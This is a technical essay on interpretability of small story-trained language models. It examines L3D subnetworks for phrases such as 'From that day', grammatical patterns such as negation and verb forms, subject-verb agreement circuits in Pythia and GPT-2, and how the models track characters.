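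One possible reason an attention block has a subnetwork for "Thank", even if the current token is enough, is that a head attends mostly to the current position. The head's value-output product would then work on that token alone. The output bias, which L3D also decomposes, could contribute too.

But the block may also do nothing specific to "Thank you". Almost anything it added to the residual stream at "Thank" could disturb the prediction of "you", and this would show up in the gradient even if earlier layers had already determined the prediction. To test whether the block contributes, one would have to remove its output at that position and see whether "you" becomes less likely.

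### Bigram subnetworks in larger models

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for the weights that handle pairs like these in Pythia and GPT-2 models with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters. Their subnetworks are subsets of a model's weights, whereas L3D's are directions that can involve every weight in the block.

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a bigram prediction uses only the current token. Chang and Bergen wanted the smallest set of weights that would make bigram predictions with all the others at zero. They kept a trained model's weights fixed and gave each one a mask value between 0 and 1, by which they multiplied it. (They left the embeddings and layer normalization unmasked.) They then adjusted the masks to minimize

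$$\text{loss} = H\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\, P_{\text{masked}}\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}(M)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the masked model's predictions match the bigram probabilities. The second term is the average mask value, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer weights active. During the search, Chang and Bergen gradually pushed the masks toward 0 or 1, so each weight ended up either in the subnetwork or out of it.

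The researchers checked the result using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token. In every model, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated with those of the bigram predictions at 0.96 or higher, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. About 10 million weights were enough regardless of model size, and in the largest Pythia model, 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings already reached a correlation of 0.959.

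The first MLP contained more of these weights than any other block. In the same Pythia model at the end of training, attention blocks contained 17.9 percent of them, with 11.6 percent in value and output matrices and 6.3 percent in query and key matrices. Chang and Bergen find this split fairly intuitive, since bigram predictions don't require information from tokens before the current one. They suggest that the value and output matrices may store some of the bigram information, or may just keep the subnetwork's activations similar to the full model's.

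A search over so many masks could probably find weights that imitate bigrams even if the model didn't use them that way. Chang and Bergen found such subnetworks in models with random weights, though the correlations were lower. Their best evidence that the trained models rely on these weights comes from ablation. Removing the bigram subnetwork damaged the model's predictions about as much as removing a slightly larger set chosen to preserve the model's full predictions. Removing a random set of the same size and layout as the bigram subnetwork had almost no effect.

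If the story model works similarly, its first MLP contributes most to predicting "Thank you", and a middle attention block adds little. That would support the view that subnetwork 59 mostly reflects how sensitive the prediction is. However, these results don't apply directly to the story model. Chang and Bergen's figure of 10 million excludes embeddings, and the story model has fewer non-embedding weights than that. They also used web text, which contains far more word pairs than children's stories.

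### How attention could get from "From that" to "day"

To continue "From that", some attention block has to move information about "From" to the position of "that". The following account is a hypothesis that Chrisman and colleagues did not test, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the text is "too because she helped the bird. From that". A head could use a previous-token pattern, in which each position attends to the one just before it. The model can learn this because it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the query at position 9 ("that") can match the key at position 8 ("From") whatever the words are. If the score is 5 for "From" and 0 for each of the other eight tokens, the softmax gives "From" an attention weight of 0.95.

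The value-output product then determines the head's output at "that". If it maps the vector for "From" to one that would raise the logit of "day" by 4 at full attention, the actual increase is about 3.8. Suppose the logits would otherwise be 2 for "was", 2 for "she" and 1 for "day", and every other token is negligible. The increase raises the probability of "day" from 16 percent to 89 percent.

This simple version would also wrongly promote "day" after "From the". Elhage and colleagues point out that once a head's attention to an earlier token is fixed, what it moves depends only on that token. The value vector at "From" can't contain anything about "that", because the model can't use later text, so the head would write the same thing after "From the" as after "From that". If "tree" and "park" have logits of 4 after "From the" and "day" has 0, the same increase would take "day" from 1 percent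 to 29 percent.

One fix is to make the attention pattern more specific, so that a head attends strongly to "From" only when the current token is "that". Elhage and colleagues call the resulting rule a skip-trigram. It raises the probability of a particular next token when one token is current and another appears anywhere earlier. The other fix is to keep the general previous-token pattern and have the head write only that the previous token was "From". A later MLP could then combine this with the current token and raise the probability of "day" only when both match.

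The second version seems more efficient, since one previous-token head could serve many phrases, including "shook his" and "had an". Later work on other models makes such heads plausible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes previous-token behavior spread across the heads of an early attention layer, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a GPT-2 head that signals when the previous token is a name.

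Both of those examples come from fairly early layers, while L3D probably decomposed the fifth of eight. By then, an earlier head may already have moved information about "From" to the position of "that", and the block could make "day" more likely by attending to "that" itself. Checking how much of subnetwork 0 lies in the query and key matrices could help distinguish these explanations. An attention pattern specific to "From that" should involve those matrices heavily, whereas a block that only reads information already in place would mainly need the value and output matrices.

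### How the training stories shape the phrases

Many of the model's predictions follow simple counts from its training text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories and compared its predictions with rules based on such counts. Each rule keeps some of the recent tokens, drops others, and treats others as wildcards. For "From that", the rule that keeps both tokens gives "day" the probability

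$$\frac{\text{count}(\textit{From that day})}{\text{count}(\textit{From that}\ +\ \text{any token})}$$

A rule that keeps only "that" would give "day" a much lower probability. When Nguyen used the best-fitting rule for each context, the rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token 79 percent of the time. This measure is generous because he picked each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and there are 378 rules that look back up to seven tokens. He calls the result a description of the predictions and not an explanation, since it doesn't tell us in advance which rule will fit.

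TinyStories is also unusually repetitive. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* reports how many stories contain each of the most common four-word phrases, based on a random tenth of each dataset:

| TinyStories phrase | Share of stories | SimpleStories phrase | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| once upon a time | 59.38% | took a deep breath | 7.49% |
| there was a little | 28.24% | the sun began to | 4.95% |
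| a little girl named | 16.52% | from that day on | 4.32% |
| a time there was | 11.55% | felt a spark of | 3.71% |
| from that day on | 9.73% | felt a rush of | 3.46% |

SimpleStories has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. To avoid identical openings, the prompts specified the part of speech and first letter of each story's first word. They also specified a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature. One prompt asks for lyric stories about responsibility that include secret societies and, if possible, start with a noun beginning with "p". The stories average 225 words, against 175 in TinyStories. Each phrase therefore has more chances to appear, which makes the drop from 59 to 7 percent more striking. The grammar is still fairly repetitive. About 89 percent of the stories contain at least one of the dataset's hundred most common six-word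 sequences of parts of speech, compared with all of the stories in TinyStories.

The phrase counts also allow a rough check on L3D's activation fractions. If an average TinyStories story has about 210 tokens, a 16-token excerpt covers around 8 percent of it, so roughly 4 or 5 percent of excerpts should contain "Once upon a". Subnetwork 5 is active on 10.7 percent of excerpts, so it must also be active on many that don't contain the phrase. Subnetwork 80 is active on only 1.2 percent, so it is apparently inactive on most excerpts that contain the phrase. Neither label fully describes when its subnetwork is active.

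To see whether this repetition affects a model's weights, the SimpleStories researchers trained two one-layer models, one on each dataset. Each had about 8 million parameters and a width of 512. They used bilinear MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of the input instead of applying a nonlinear function to each neuron. This makes it possible to read the MLP's effect on the next token directly from the weights, as a table of input pairs such as "three" and "little" leading to "pigs". The researchers then set attention aside, which leaves each token to interact only with itself. In symbols, the score from current token $t$ to next token $o$ is

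$$B_{t,o} = u_o^T\, P\,\big[(W e_t) \odot (V e_t)\big]$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $W$ and $V$ are the two linear functions, $\odot$ multiplies their results entry by entry, $P$ maps the product back to the residual stream, and $u_o$ turns it into a logit for $o$.

The table has about 10 million entries. Most follow a normal distribution, with a long tail of outliers. The researchers sorted the 10,000 highest entries into three categories. Compound pairs join two pieces of one word, such as "decor" and "ations". Word pairs join two whole words, such as "ran" and "to". The third category, "other", holds the rest.

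Compound pairs were very common in both models, but the TinyStories model had more word pairs among its strongest outliers. Its top entry, at rank 0, led from the start-of-text marker to "once", and the entry at rank 70 led from "once" to "upon". L3D's subnetwork 34 may be related, since its top texts are blank and its first logit is "Once". The researchers' sample from the SimpleStories model's 100 strongest entries contained only one word pair, "want" and "to". Between 6 and 10 percent of the TinyStories model's outliers involved stray characters that the model had learned, probably from encoding errors in the dataset.

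This is decent evidence that repeated phrases affect a model's weights, though it comes from one small model per dataset. The analysis can't explain "From that day" because it leaves out attention. The tokenizer also matters, because a smaller vocabulary splits more words and so creates more compound pairs for a model to learn. The examples from both models contain word pieces in the style of the SimpleStories tokenizer, which has 4,096 tokens, while the original TinyStories models use GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257.

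Repetition in the stories could affect L3D's results directly, apart from its effect on the model. L3D computed its gradients from TinyStories excerpts, and excerpts that reach the same point in the same phrase produce similar gradients. Because L3D looks for recurring directions, it will pick these up easily whether or not the model has a part dedicated to the phrase. Running L3D on the same model with excerpts from SimpleStories would help separate the two effects. If the subnetworks for "Once upon a time" disappeared, that would suggest they depended on the choice of excerpts. "From that day on" is common in both datasets, so its subnetworks should appear either way.

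## Subnetworks that handle grammar

Many of the other subnetworks that Chrisman and colleagues list look grammatical. Their top texts stop in different sentences, but the next word does the same grammatical job in each. These twelve cover six constructions:

| Subnetwork | Activation fraction | Where the five top texts stop | Example | First logits for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.067 | "did" (four), "does" | We are sorry, plant. We did | not, t, opposite |
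| 19 | 0.060 | "did" (three), "does", "have" | This is too difficult." But Lily did | not, if, ake |
| 63 | 0.057 | "did" (all five) | fun. They did | not, orb, iour |
| 65 | 0.243 | "did" (three), "do", "does" | might fall in!" Ben did | not, 't, generation |
| 31 | 0.062 | "said," (two), "says," (two), "say," | Lily nodded and said, | quotation mark, attered, cher |
| 47 | 0.075 | "said," (four), "replied," | you want." Tim said, | quotation mark, ayer, est |
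| 44 | 0.085 | "in" (all five) | play and run in | the, sect, Christ |
| 56 | 0.085 | "in" (four), "on" | she saw a butterfly flying in | a, the, her |
| 64 | 0.179 | "to" (three), "we'll", "could" | "Do you want to | play, go, race |
| 50 | 0.082 | "girl" (two), "boy", "cat", "dog" | there was a graceful cat | full stop, who, called |
| 15 | 0.178 | unfinished words (four), "Max" | As they j | ogging, olly, ogg |
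| 69 | 0.084 | unfinished words (four), "his" | Lily gigg | led, sacked, decreased |

Any of these could reflect a grammatical rule or a list of frequent strings. If the model has only learned that "not" often follows "did", it will predict "not" after every "did", even in "What did". If it has learned a rule, its prediction should depend on the role of "did" in the sentence and carry over to word combinations that never occur in the training stories. The top texts can't distinguish the two, because they come from TinyStories, where a rule and a list of strings usually lead to the same next word.

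*Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) studies how people and networks learn subject-verb agreement. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with about 1.6 million parameters on generated sentences, deliberately never using some nouns as the subject of particular verbs. A model that picks the right verb form for one of these withheld pairs can't be repeating a pair it memorized. Testing L3D's subnetworks this way would require searching TinyStories for combinations that never occur and writing new texts that contain them.

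### Negation after "did"

In the four negation subnetworks, "not" has the highest logit for every text that ends with "do", "does" or "did". Of these 19 texts, 15 end with "did". The other four are slight evidence that the subnetworks learned something more general than the pair "did not", but memorizing "do not", "does not" and "did not" separately would explain the results just as well.

Questions would be a good test of whether a subnetwork responds to "did" alone, since "What did" usually leads to "you" or "he". Another good test would be a pair such as "Mom told Tom to stop, and he did" and "Mom told Tom to stop, but he did", since a full stop naturally follows the first and "not" the second. If a subnetwork has the same effect on both, it probably responds to "did" alone. One could also try "could", "was" and "will", which take "not" in the same position. None of the 19 texts stops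 at one of these verbs, so they provide no evidence of a general rule about auxiliary verbs.

"We did" can also continue with an object, as in "We did something wrong". L3D has a separate subnetwork for this, subnetwork 94. It includes the same apology to a plant as subnetwork 8, but its first logits are "a", "something" and "it". The subnetworks for "From that" show a similar division. L3D often seems to use one direction for the most common next word and another for the alternatives.

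### Why "not" appears in so many subnetworks

Besides these four, "not" has the highest logit after "did" in four of subnetwork 97's five top texts, two of subnetwork 52's and one of subnetwork 12's. This has at least three possible explanations.

The model might have several redundant mechanisms that each make "not" more likely, but L3D only gains from using separate directions for them if their proportions in the gradient vary between texts. If two mechanisms in the block both acted after every "did", each text's gradient would contain both in about the same proportion, and a single direction could rebuild them together.

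The subnetworks might instead cover different contexts. In subnetworks 8 and 63, the subject is a pronoun in four of the five texts. In subnetwork 19, all four texts that lead to "not" have a name as the subject, and in subnetwork 65, four of five do. Subnetworks 8 and 63 also differ, since three of the texts for 8 are direct speech with "I" or "we", while those for 63 are narration, mostly with "they".

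This division is suggestive, but the samples are tiny and overlap. "Sara did" appears with the same preceding sentence in 63 and 65, and 63 shares two texts with 97. Even a real division wouldn't require separate mechanisms, as with the opening sentence of a story. If a head attends to the subject, "They did" and "Tom did" give different gradients for its value matrix, although the head does the same thing in both cases.

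The third possibility is that the number of subnetworks determines how finely L3D divides a computation. Chrisman and colleagues varied this number for a small network that squares each of five inputs. With 3 subnetworks, L3D covered only three inputs. With 10 or 15, the error fell, and each subnetwork still corresponded to a single input. Only a few subnetworks were dead, so some inputs must have had more than one. In another toy model, which computes linear combinations of its inputs, they gave L3D 8 subnetworks for 6 groups of inputs, and the extra ones went unused.

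The difference makes sense because when a network squares a number, its gradient changes direction as the number changes, so additional directions reduce the error. The story model is also nonlinear, and "did not" is common in children's stories. The choice of 100 subnetworks therefore probably explains at least part of the split, with the type of subject influencing where the split falls. Running L3D with 50 and 200 subnetworks, and from several random starting points, would test this. If the number of negation subnetworks grew with the total, the split would be weak evidence about the model. A division between names and pronouns that appeared repeatedly across these runs would need an explanation.

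### Quotation marks and determiners

Subnetworks 31 and 47 both involve the quotation mark that opens a line of dialogue. In 47, the speaker comes directly before the verb, as in "Tim said," or "Tom replied,". In 31, the sentence usually describes an action first, as in "Lily nodded and said,". Together the samples cover "say", "says", "said" and "replied", so the subnetworks don't depend on a single string.

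But "said," doesn't always lead to a new quotation. Two other texts in L3D's table continue with "Tom said, shaking his" and "Lily and Tom said, nodding". In both, the previous quotation ends with a comma, which shows that "said" belongs to the words just spoken. In the first text for subnetwork 47, the quotation ends with a full stop, so "Tim said," has to introduce a new one. A simple test would compare `"I can help." Tom said,` with `"I can help," Tom said,`. If the subnetwork has much less impact on the version with the comma, it responds to the punctuation. Replacing "said" with a rare verb like "announced", and then with a verb like "jumped", would show whether it responds differently to verbs of speaking than to other verbs.

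The evidence for a rule is weaker for determiners (words like "the", "a" and "her"). Nine of the ten top texts for subnetworks 44 and 56 stop at "in", and the tenth stops at "on". "The" is the first logit for all five texts in 44, so frequent strings like "in the" would be enough to explain that subnetwork's behavior. Texts that stop at "beneath" or "beside" would show whether it covers prepositions in general.

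Subnetwork 56 seems more involved in predicting the next determiner. After "The duck is swimming in" its first logit is "a", and after "their toys in" it is "their". English normally uses "a" for a pond that is new to the story and "the" for one already mentioned. One could put "There was a pond" before the sentence about the duck and check whether the subnetwork's effect moves from "a" to "the". A list of word pairs could not produce that change, because the last few words stay the same.

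### Verbs after "to"

Subnetwork 64 is the best candidate for a grammatical rule. Its texts stop at "what to", "want to", "need to", "we'll" and "could", which all require a verb in its base form, such as "go" rather than "goes" or "went". All 25 of its listed logits are for base-form verbs, with none of the odd word fragments that fill most of the other lists. The verbs also suit their contexts, including "play", "race" and "slide" after "Do you want to", and "find", "get" and "fix" after "Don't worry, we'll".

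Still, "to" is often a preposition, as in "They went to the hospital". Testing pairs such as "Tom wanted to" and "Tom listened to" would show whether subnetwork 64 distinguishes the two uses. It may also be limited to certain verbs. For the text "She did not know what to", the words listed for subnetwork 64 are "do", "eat", "cook", "wash" and "pack", while those for subnetwork 75 are "do", "think", "see", "hear" and "smell". So subnetwork 64 might have more to do with physical activities than with verbs in general.

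Verbs after "didn't" also take the base form. In this position, subnetwork 39 lists "know", "want" and "like", even though the surrounding stories are mostly in the past tense. The subnetwork may be applying the same rule to another trigger, or the result may reflect how common the phrases "didn't know" and "didn't want" are. Testing a verb that the stories use often but never after "didn't" would help distinguish these explanations.

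A circuit from another story model suggests that deciding to produce a verb and deciding which verb to produce can be partly separate. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories in which only the eight most active neurons of each MLP are used at each position. Given a text in which Jack is hungry and goes looking for "something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. When all but 11 MLP neurons are set to zero, "eat" keeps 95 percent of that probability. When only those 11 are set to zero, it keeps 20 percent.

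Some of these neurons respond to the individual words "for", "something" and "to", others to hunger or to a named character, and those in the later layers promote "eat". When Korznikov and colleagues set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while words like "spin", "point" and "wonder", which are also verbs in their base form, became more likely. The change removed the information that favored "eat", but the model apparently still predicted a verb. However, this is one example with a few selected words, and the circuit consists only of MLP neurons, so it doesn't show which attention heads bring the information about hunger to the end of the text.

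### Noun phrases and word endings

Subnetwork 50 is active after a new character is introduced, and its logits include "who", "called" and "with". Four of its five texts are story openings of the form "there was a little girl". The fifth, "Tim saw his friend, a big dog", comes from the middle of a story, which suggests that the subnetwork isn't tied to the opening sentence. Its listed logits don't include "named", the most common continuation, which belongs to subnetwork 95. One could test the subnetwork with objects, as in "there was a red ball". Objects take "that" rather than "who", so a subnetwork that follows the grammar should affect "that" in this case.

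The logits suggest that subnetworks 15 and 69 affect which grammatical form of a word the model chooses, such as "giggles", "giggled" or "giggling". At first the subnetworks seem only to finish words that the tokenizer has split, such as "tripped", which becomes "tri" and "pped". Finishing a word takes little grammar, because very few endings can follow a fragment like "gigg", but choosing the right form takes more.

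Every text for subnetwork 15 has at least one "-ing" ending among its logits, including "apping" after "cl", "ogging" after "j" and "ging" after "tug". The fifth text ends with a complete word, at "named Max", and four of its five logits are "playing", "coming", "looking" and "walking". After "Tim and Sue laughed and cl", the correct ending would be "apped", which isn't on the list. Since the lists use absolute values, the subnetwork might make "-ing" forms less likely there.

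Subnetwork 69 may do something similar for the past tense. After "Lily gigg", its logits are "led", "sacked", "decreased", "yielded" and "uted". "Decreased" makes no sense there, but it has the same grammatical form as "giggled". For the same text, subnetwork 67's logits include "les", "ly", "ling" and "le", and subnetwork 91's first logit is "led". Subnetwork 69 also covers some text that doesn't fit the past-tense pattern, such as "pudd", which becomes "puddles", and "shaking his", which leads to "hand".

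One could test for tense by comparing "Tom smiled and Lily gigg" with "Tom smiles and Lily gigg". A made-up verb would be a stricter test, because if the subnetwork raises the probability of "ed" after "Yesterday Tom zib", it can't be relying on a memorized word.

### Agreement in Pythia

Researchers have studied subject-verb agreement more closely than any other grammatical computation in larger models. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to match "keys", although "cabinet" is closer, so predicting the verb from the previous word alone would often give the wrong form.

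*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks this computation through the training of Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from many stages of training. The study used pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, and ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m that started from different random seeds. Its minimal pairs differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors".

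For each text, they computed the logarithm of how many times likelier the right verb is than the wrong one. The average, which they call the agreement gap $G$, is 3.48 for the finished pythia-1b, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely. They then measured two properties of a proposed circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{mean}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

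$G_{\text{mean}}$ is the gap after replacing the circuit's activations with their averages. $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the gap after replacing them with the activations from the other text of the pair, and $G_{\text{other}}$ is the gap when the model runs on that other text. $G_{\text{swap}}$ and $G_{\text{other}}$ still compare the same two verbs, so a complete reversal would change the gap from 3.48 to −3.48.

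The models learned agreement quickly. None reached even 2 percent accuracy by step 512, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both texts right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, pythia-1b was at 99.0 percent and the median pythia-410m at 96.9 percent. Accuracy then fell slightly, to 94.8 and 91.7 percent, but the parts responsible changed a great deal. For pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues report:

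| Training step | Neurons at the subject | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The neuron column shows how many top-ranked neurons it takes to reach 50 percent on both measures, and the percentages give the lower of the two measures for each head. The neuron counts are estimates, and the count for pythia-1b rises again at the end if the threshold is 70 percent. But the initial drop is large, and the ten smaller models show it too. Their counts were between 345 and 766 at step 2,000, and eight of the ten finished between 6 and 58. The counts for the other two jumped after sudden setbacks in training, and one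 of them finished at 255. The leading head changed in six of the ten.

Yao and colleagues then built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head from the fully trained pythia-1b. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. Head 7 of layer 13 carries the subject's number to the position before the verb, where three neurons push the model toward the correct verb and five push it away. Replacing those five neurons' activations with their averages increases the gap between the correct and incorrect verbs by about 25 percent. A single direction out of the 256 in the head's value vector accounts for essentially all of the head's effect. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, had already found a head in another model, coincidentally also head 7 of layer 13, that writes the subject's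 number along one direction, which later neurons read.

The circuit's necessity is 78 percent and its sufficiency 83 percent. Sufficiency is 82 percent for subjects that Yao and colleagues hadn't used to find the circuit, 85 percent for new verbs, and 82 percent for sentences from Wikipedia. This is strong evidence that the circuit handles number in general rather than specific strings. But adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", lowers sufficiency to 42 percent, so the neurons that choose the verb may work mainly right after a noun. The researchers also selected some neurons by hand and don't claim that the circuit is complete.

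### Agreement in GPT-2 small

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, looked for a circuit among GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. The model has to prefer "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". Africa ranked the heads by how much the prediction changed when their activations came from a contrasting prompt, then added heads to the circuit one at a time, replacing the output of all the others with activations from random prompts.

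| Setting | Heads in the circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named subject | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Plural subject | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Negation ("Alice does not") | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verbs | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All complications combined | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The 12-head circuit performs nearly as well as the full model, but it was tested only on prompts with a singular subject. Heads that always favored "walks" would pass this test whatever the subject. Prompts with plural subjects should reveal such a bias, and on these the expanded circuit does barely better than guessing between the two verbs. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring correct results on both texts of a pair.

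Africa is also skeptical of the poor results, because adding one head at a time can miss heads that only help in combination. The search left out MLP neurons too, which make up nearly all of the Pythia circuit. Several heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, so they may have nothing to do with agreement, even though that token happens to be the subject.

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports no circuit whose removal substantially lowers agreement performance, and suggests that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly. In the fully trained pythia-1b, by contrast, one head carries most of the signal. Early in that model's training, however, two other heads shared the work, so a model's redundancy may depend on when training stops.

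### Agreement in story models

No one appears to have published a circuit for subject-verb agreement in a model trained on simple stories. L3D's table has no obvious candidate either, though the 8-million-parameter model may still have one. Most of its training stories are in the past tense, where "walked" is correct for any subject and only "was" and "were" differ, so agreement matters for fewer predictions than in present-tense text.

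L3D may also have decomposed the wrong block. The leading head ends up, on average, about 83 percent of the way through the layers in the pythia-410m models and about 81 percent in pythia-1b. In an eight-layer model, that would be the seventh or eighth block, not the fifth, though the head may be elsewhere in much smaller models.

Chrisman and colleagues propose a variation of L3D that would suit this search, which replaces the random pairs of texts with curated pairs that isolate a single behavior. For agreement, L3D could use the output for "The dogs near the trees" as the reference for "The dog near the trees". The two outputs should differ mainly in the probabilities of "was" and "were", so the gradients would mostly reflect how the block affects that choice.

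## Subnetworks and heads that track characters and subjects

Subject-verb agreement links two words in the same sentence, but a story also needs links between sentences. After "Tim could pull it easily.", grammar would allow the next sentence to begin with "He", "She" or "They". "He" is the best choice only because of the earlier text, so some attention head has to move that information to the position where the model predicts the pronoun.

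### Attention maps of a one-layer model

Eldan and Li looked for heads that track characters and subjects in a TinyStories model with one layer, a width of 1,024 and 16 attention heads. They chose a one-layer model because its heads affect the next word more directly than heads in a deeper model. They gave it the start of a story in which Lucy is looking for a banana and Tom offers to help, and let it write the rest. Then they plotted each head's attention over the whole text.

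Several heads attend to words a fixed distance back, with a different distance for each head. Other heads depend more on what the words mean. In one of them, "the" and "a" attend to "banana", and in another they attend to "park". In a third, most words attend to "Tom" and "Lucy". Eldan and Li suggest that the fixed-distance heads help produce words like "the" and "and", which the model can predict from nearby words. The main people and things in a story usually can't be predicted that way, so predicting them requires the other heads.

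This is plausible, but the same maps show that an attention pattern proves little. In "Lucy and Tom go to the park", the word "the" attends to "banana", yet the model writes "park". The head that attends to "park" cannot have copied the word there, because "park" hasn't appeared yet. The articles that attend to "park" all come later, and they are followed by "banana", "while" and "good friend". So either this head does something other than copy the word it attends to, or other parts of the model outweigh it.

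Eldan and Li identified these patterns by eye in a single paragraph, and they call the evidence preliminary. The head that seems to follow the characters might instead attend to any capitalized word, or to whatever the story mentions first. Running the model on a few dozen stories with different names would help settle this. Removing the head and checking whether the model still gets the names right would be a better test.

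### Why a second layer helps

Eldan and Li also tested models on short prompts that require keeping track of the context. In one of them, Alice and Jack meet a girl who says, "Hi, I'm Jane. What are your names?" These are the continuations:

| Parameters | Layers | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 | Jane asked, "Do you want to play with me?" |
| 2.5 million | 8 | Alice smiled and said, "My name is Daisy. What's your name?" |
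| 8.3 million | 8 | Alice said, "I'm Alice. What's your name?" |
| 28 million | 8 | Alice smiled and said, "I'm Alice and this is Jack." |
| 33 million | 4 | Alice said, "I'm Alice and this is Jack." |
| 33 million | 2 | Jack said, "I'm Jack. I'm three years old." |
| 21 million | 1 | Jack smiled and said, "I'm Jane. Nice to meet you!" |

The one-layer model picks a name from the story but gives it to the wrong person. It also mixes up roles in a story where Jack asks Jane whether she has seen Alice, which it continues with Alice looking for Jack. This makes sense, because a head in the first layer can read only a token's embedding and position. At "Jane", that includes the name but not the fact that Jane has just introduced herself. In a deeper model, an earlier head can add that information first.

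The 8.3-million-parameter model, which L3D decomposes, gets Alice's name right. But it leaves out Jack, and Alice asks Jane for the name she has just given. So it does some tracking, though not reliably. (GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has Jane answer her own question with "Jack and Kate".)

Each continuation is a single sample, but GPT-4's average marks are also higher for deeper models. For models of width 768 with 8 heads per layer, the mark for consistency with the story's opening rises from 7.02 with one layer to 8.16 with two. (Eldan and Li's main results give 7.25 and 8.42 for this width.) The number of heads doesn't explain the difference, because a model with two layers and only 2 heads per layer still scores 7.78.

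A second layer also adds parameters, which could raise the scores by itself. But in the main results, a two-layer model of width 512 scores higher for consistency than a one-layer model of width 1,024 (7.90 versus 7.47), even though it has about half as many weights in its layers. Their grammar scores are almost the same (7.72 and 7.77). This is fairly good evidence that depth helps with context in particular, although consistency covers objects and plot as well as characters.

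### L3D's candidates

At least nine of the subnetworks that Chrisman and colleagues list look as if they might be involved in tracking characters:

| Subnetwork | Activation fraction | Where the five top texts stop | Example | First logits for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.062 | end of a sentence (all five) | He has a hat and a coat. | He, acks, ogged |
| 55 | 0.048 | end of a sentence (all five) | so Tim could pull it easily. | He, The, Tim |
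| 24 | 0.063 | "girl named Lily." (all five) | there was a little girl named Lily. | She, He, Max |
| 42 | 0.113 | "One day," (four), "rode his bike," | Timmy. One day, | Tim, Nem, Remy |
| 71 | 0.080 | "Lily and" (four), "Anna and" | Tom said. Lily and | Tom, itt, est |
| 72 | 0.065 | "Lily and" (three), "Anna and" (two) | happy." Anna and | her, Tom, the |
| 30 | 0.048 | "her" (all five) | outside. Lily told her | mom, comma, grandma |
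| 37 | 0.070 | "her" (three), "his", "Lily's" | want to share his toys, so his | mom, inges, aining |
| 16 | 0.028 | closing quotation mark (all five) | "I bet I can go faster than you!" | He, Lily, Mia |

#### Pronouns that open a sentence

A model could produce the right pronoun without tracking any character. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) cites a study whose title raises the question of whether models are reasoning, repeating or just biased. The same question applies to subnetworks 11, 55 and 24.

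In all five texts for subnetwork 11, the model could predict the next pronoun by repeating the first word of the sentence that just ended. "They are scared." is followed by "They", and "He has a hat and a coat." is followed by "He". Copying the latest pronoun would not be enough, since "She thinks he is silly." is followed by "She", but the model wouldn't need to identify who "She" is. A full test would need texts such as "Anna was tired and went home.", where no earlier sentence opens with the pronoun.

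Copying can't fully explain subnetwork 55. "It was her friend, Tim." and "so Tim could pull it easily." both have "He" as the first logit, but neither excerpt contains a masculine pronoun to copy, so the model has to derive "He" from "Tim". The other three excerpts are less informative because one contains "her" and the other two mention no character and have both "He" and "She" among their logits.

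However, the model might predict "He" after a sentence about Tim using only a skip-trigram that links "Tim" and a full stop to "He", which ignores who did what. One could test this by comparing "Tim waved to Lily and ran home." with "Lily waved to Tim and ran home.", which contain the same words. If the subnetwork shifts the balance between "He" and "She" equally in both, it responds to the names and not to the subject.

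The top texts for subnetwork 24 all contain both "girl" and "Lily", so they can't be used to separate the two cues for "She". *PaPaformer* (2025) separates them in a test of small models whose output reads much like TinyStories. Given "There was a little girl.", all the models continued with "She". Given "There was a little girl named Timmy.", one of them wrote about Timmy playing outside and then used "He". For that model, the usual gender of the name apparently outweighed the word "girl". The same prompt would be a good test for subnetwork 24.

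Subnetwork 24 also can't be specific to this sentence. It is active on 6.3 percent of 16-token excerpts, but only about 1 percent should contain "a little girl named", based on how many TinyStories stories contain the phrase.

#### Names

Subnetworks 71 and 72 share some of their top texts and may split a task in the same way as the subnetworks for "From that". The logits for 71 are mostly names, while those for 72 include "her", as in "Lily and her mom".

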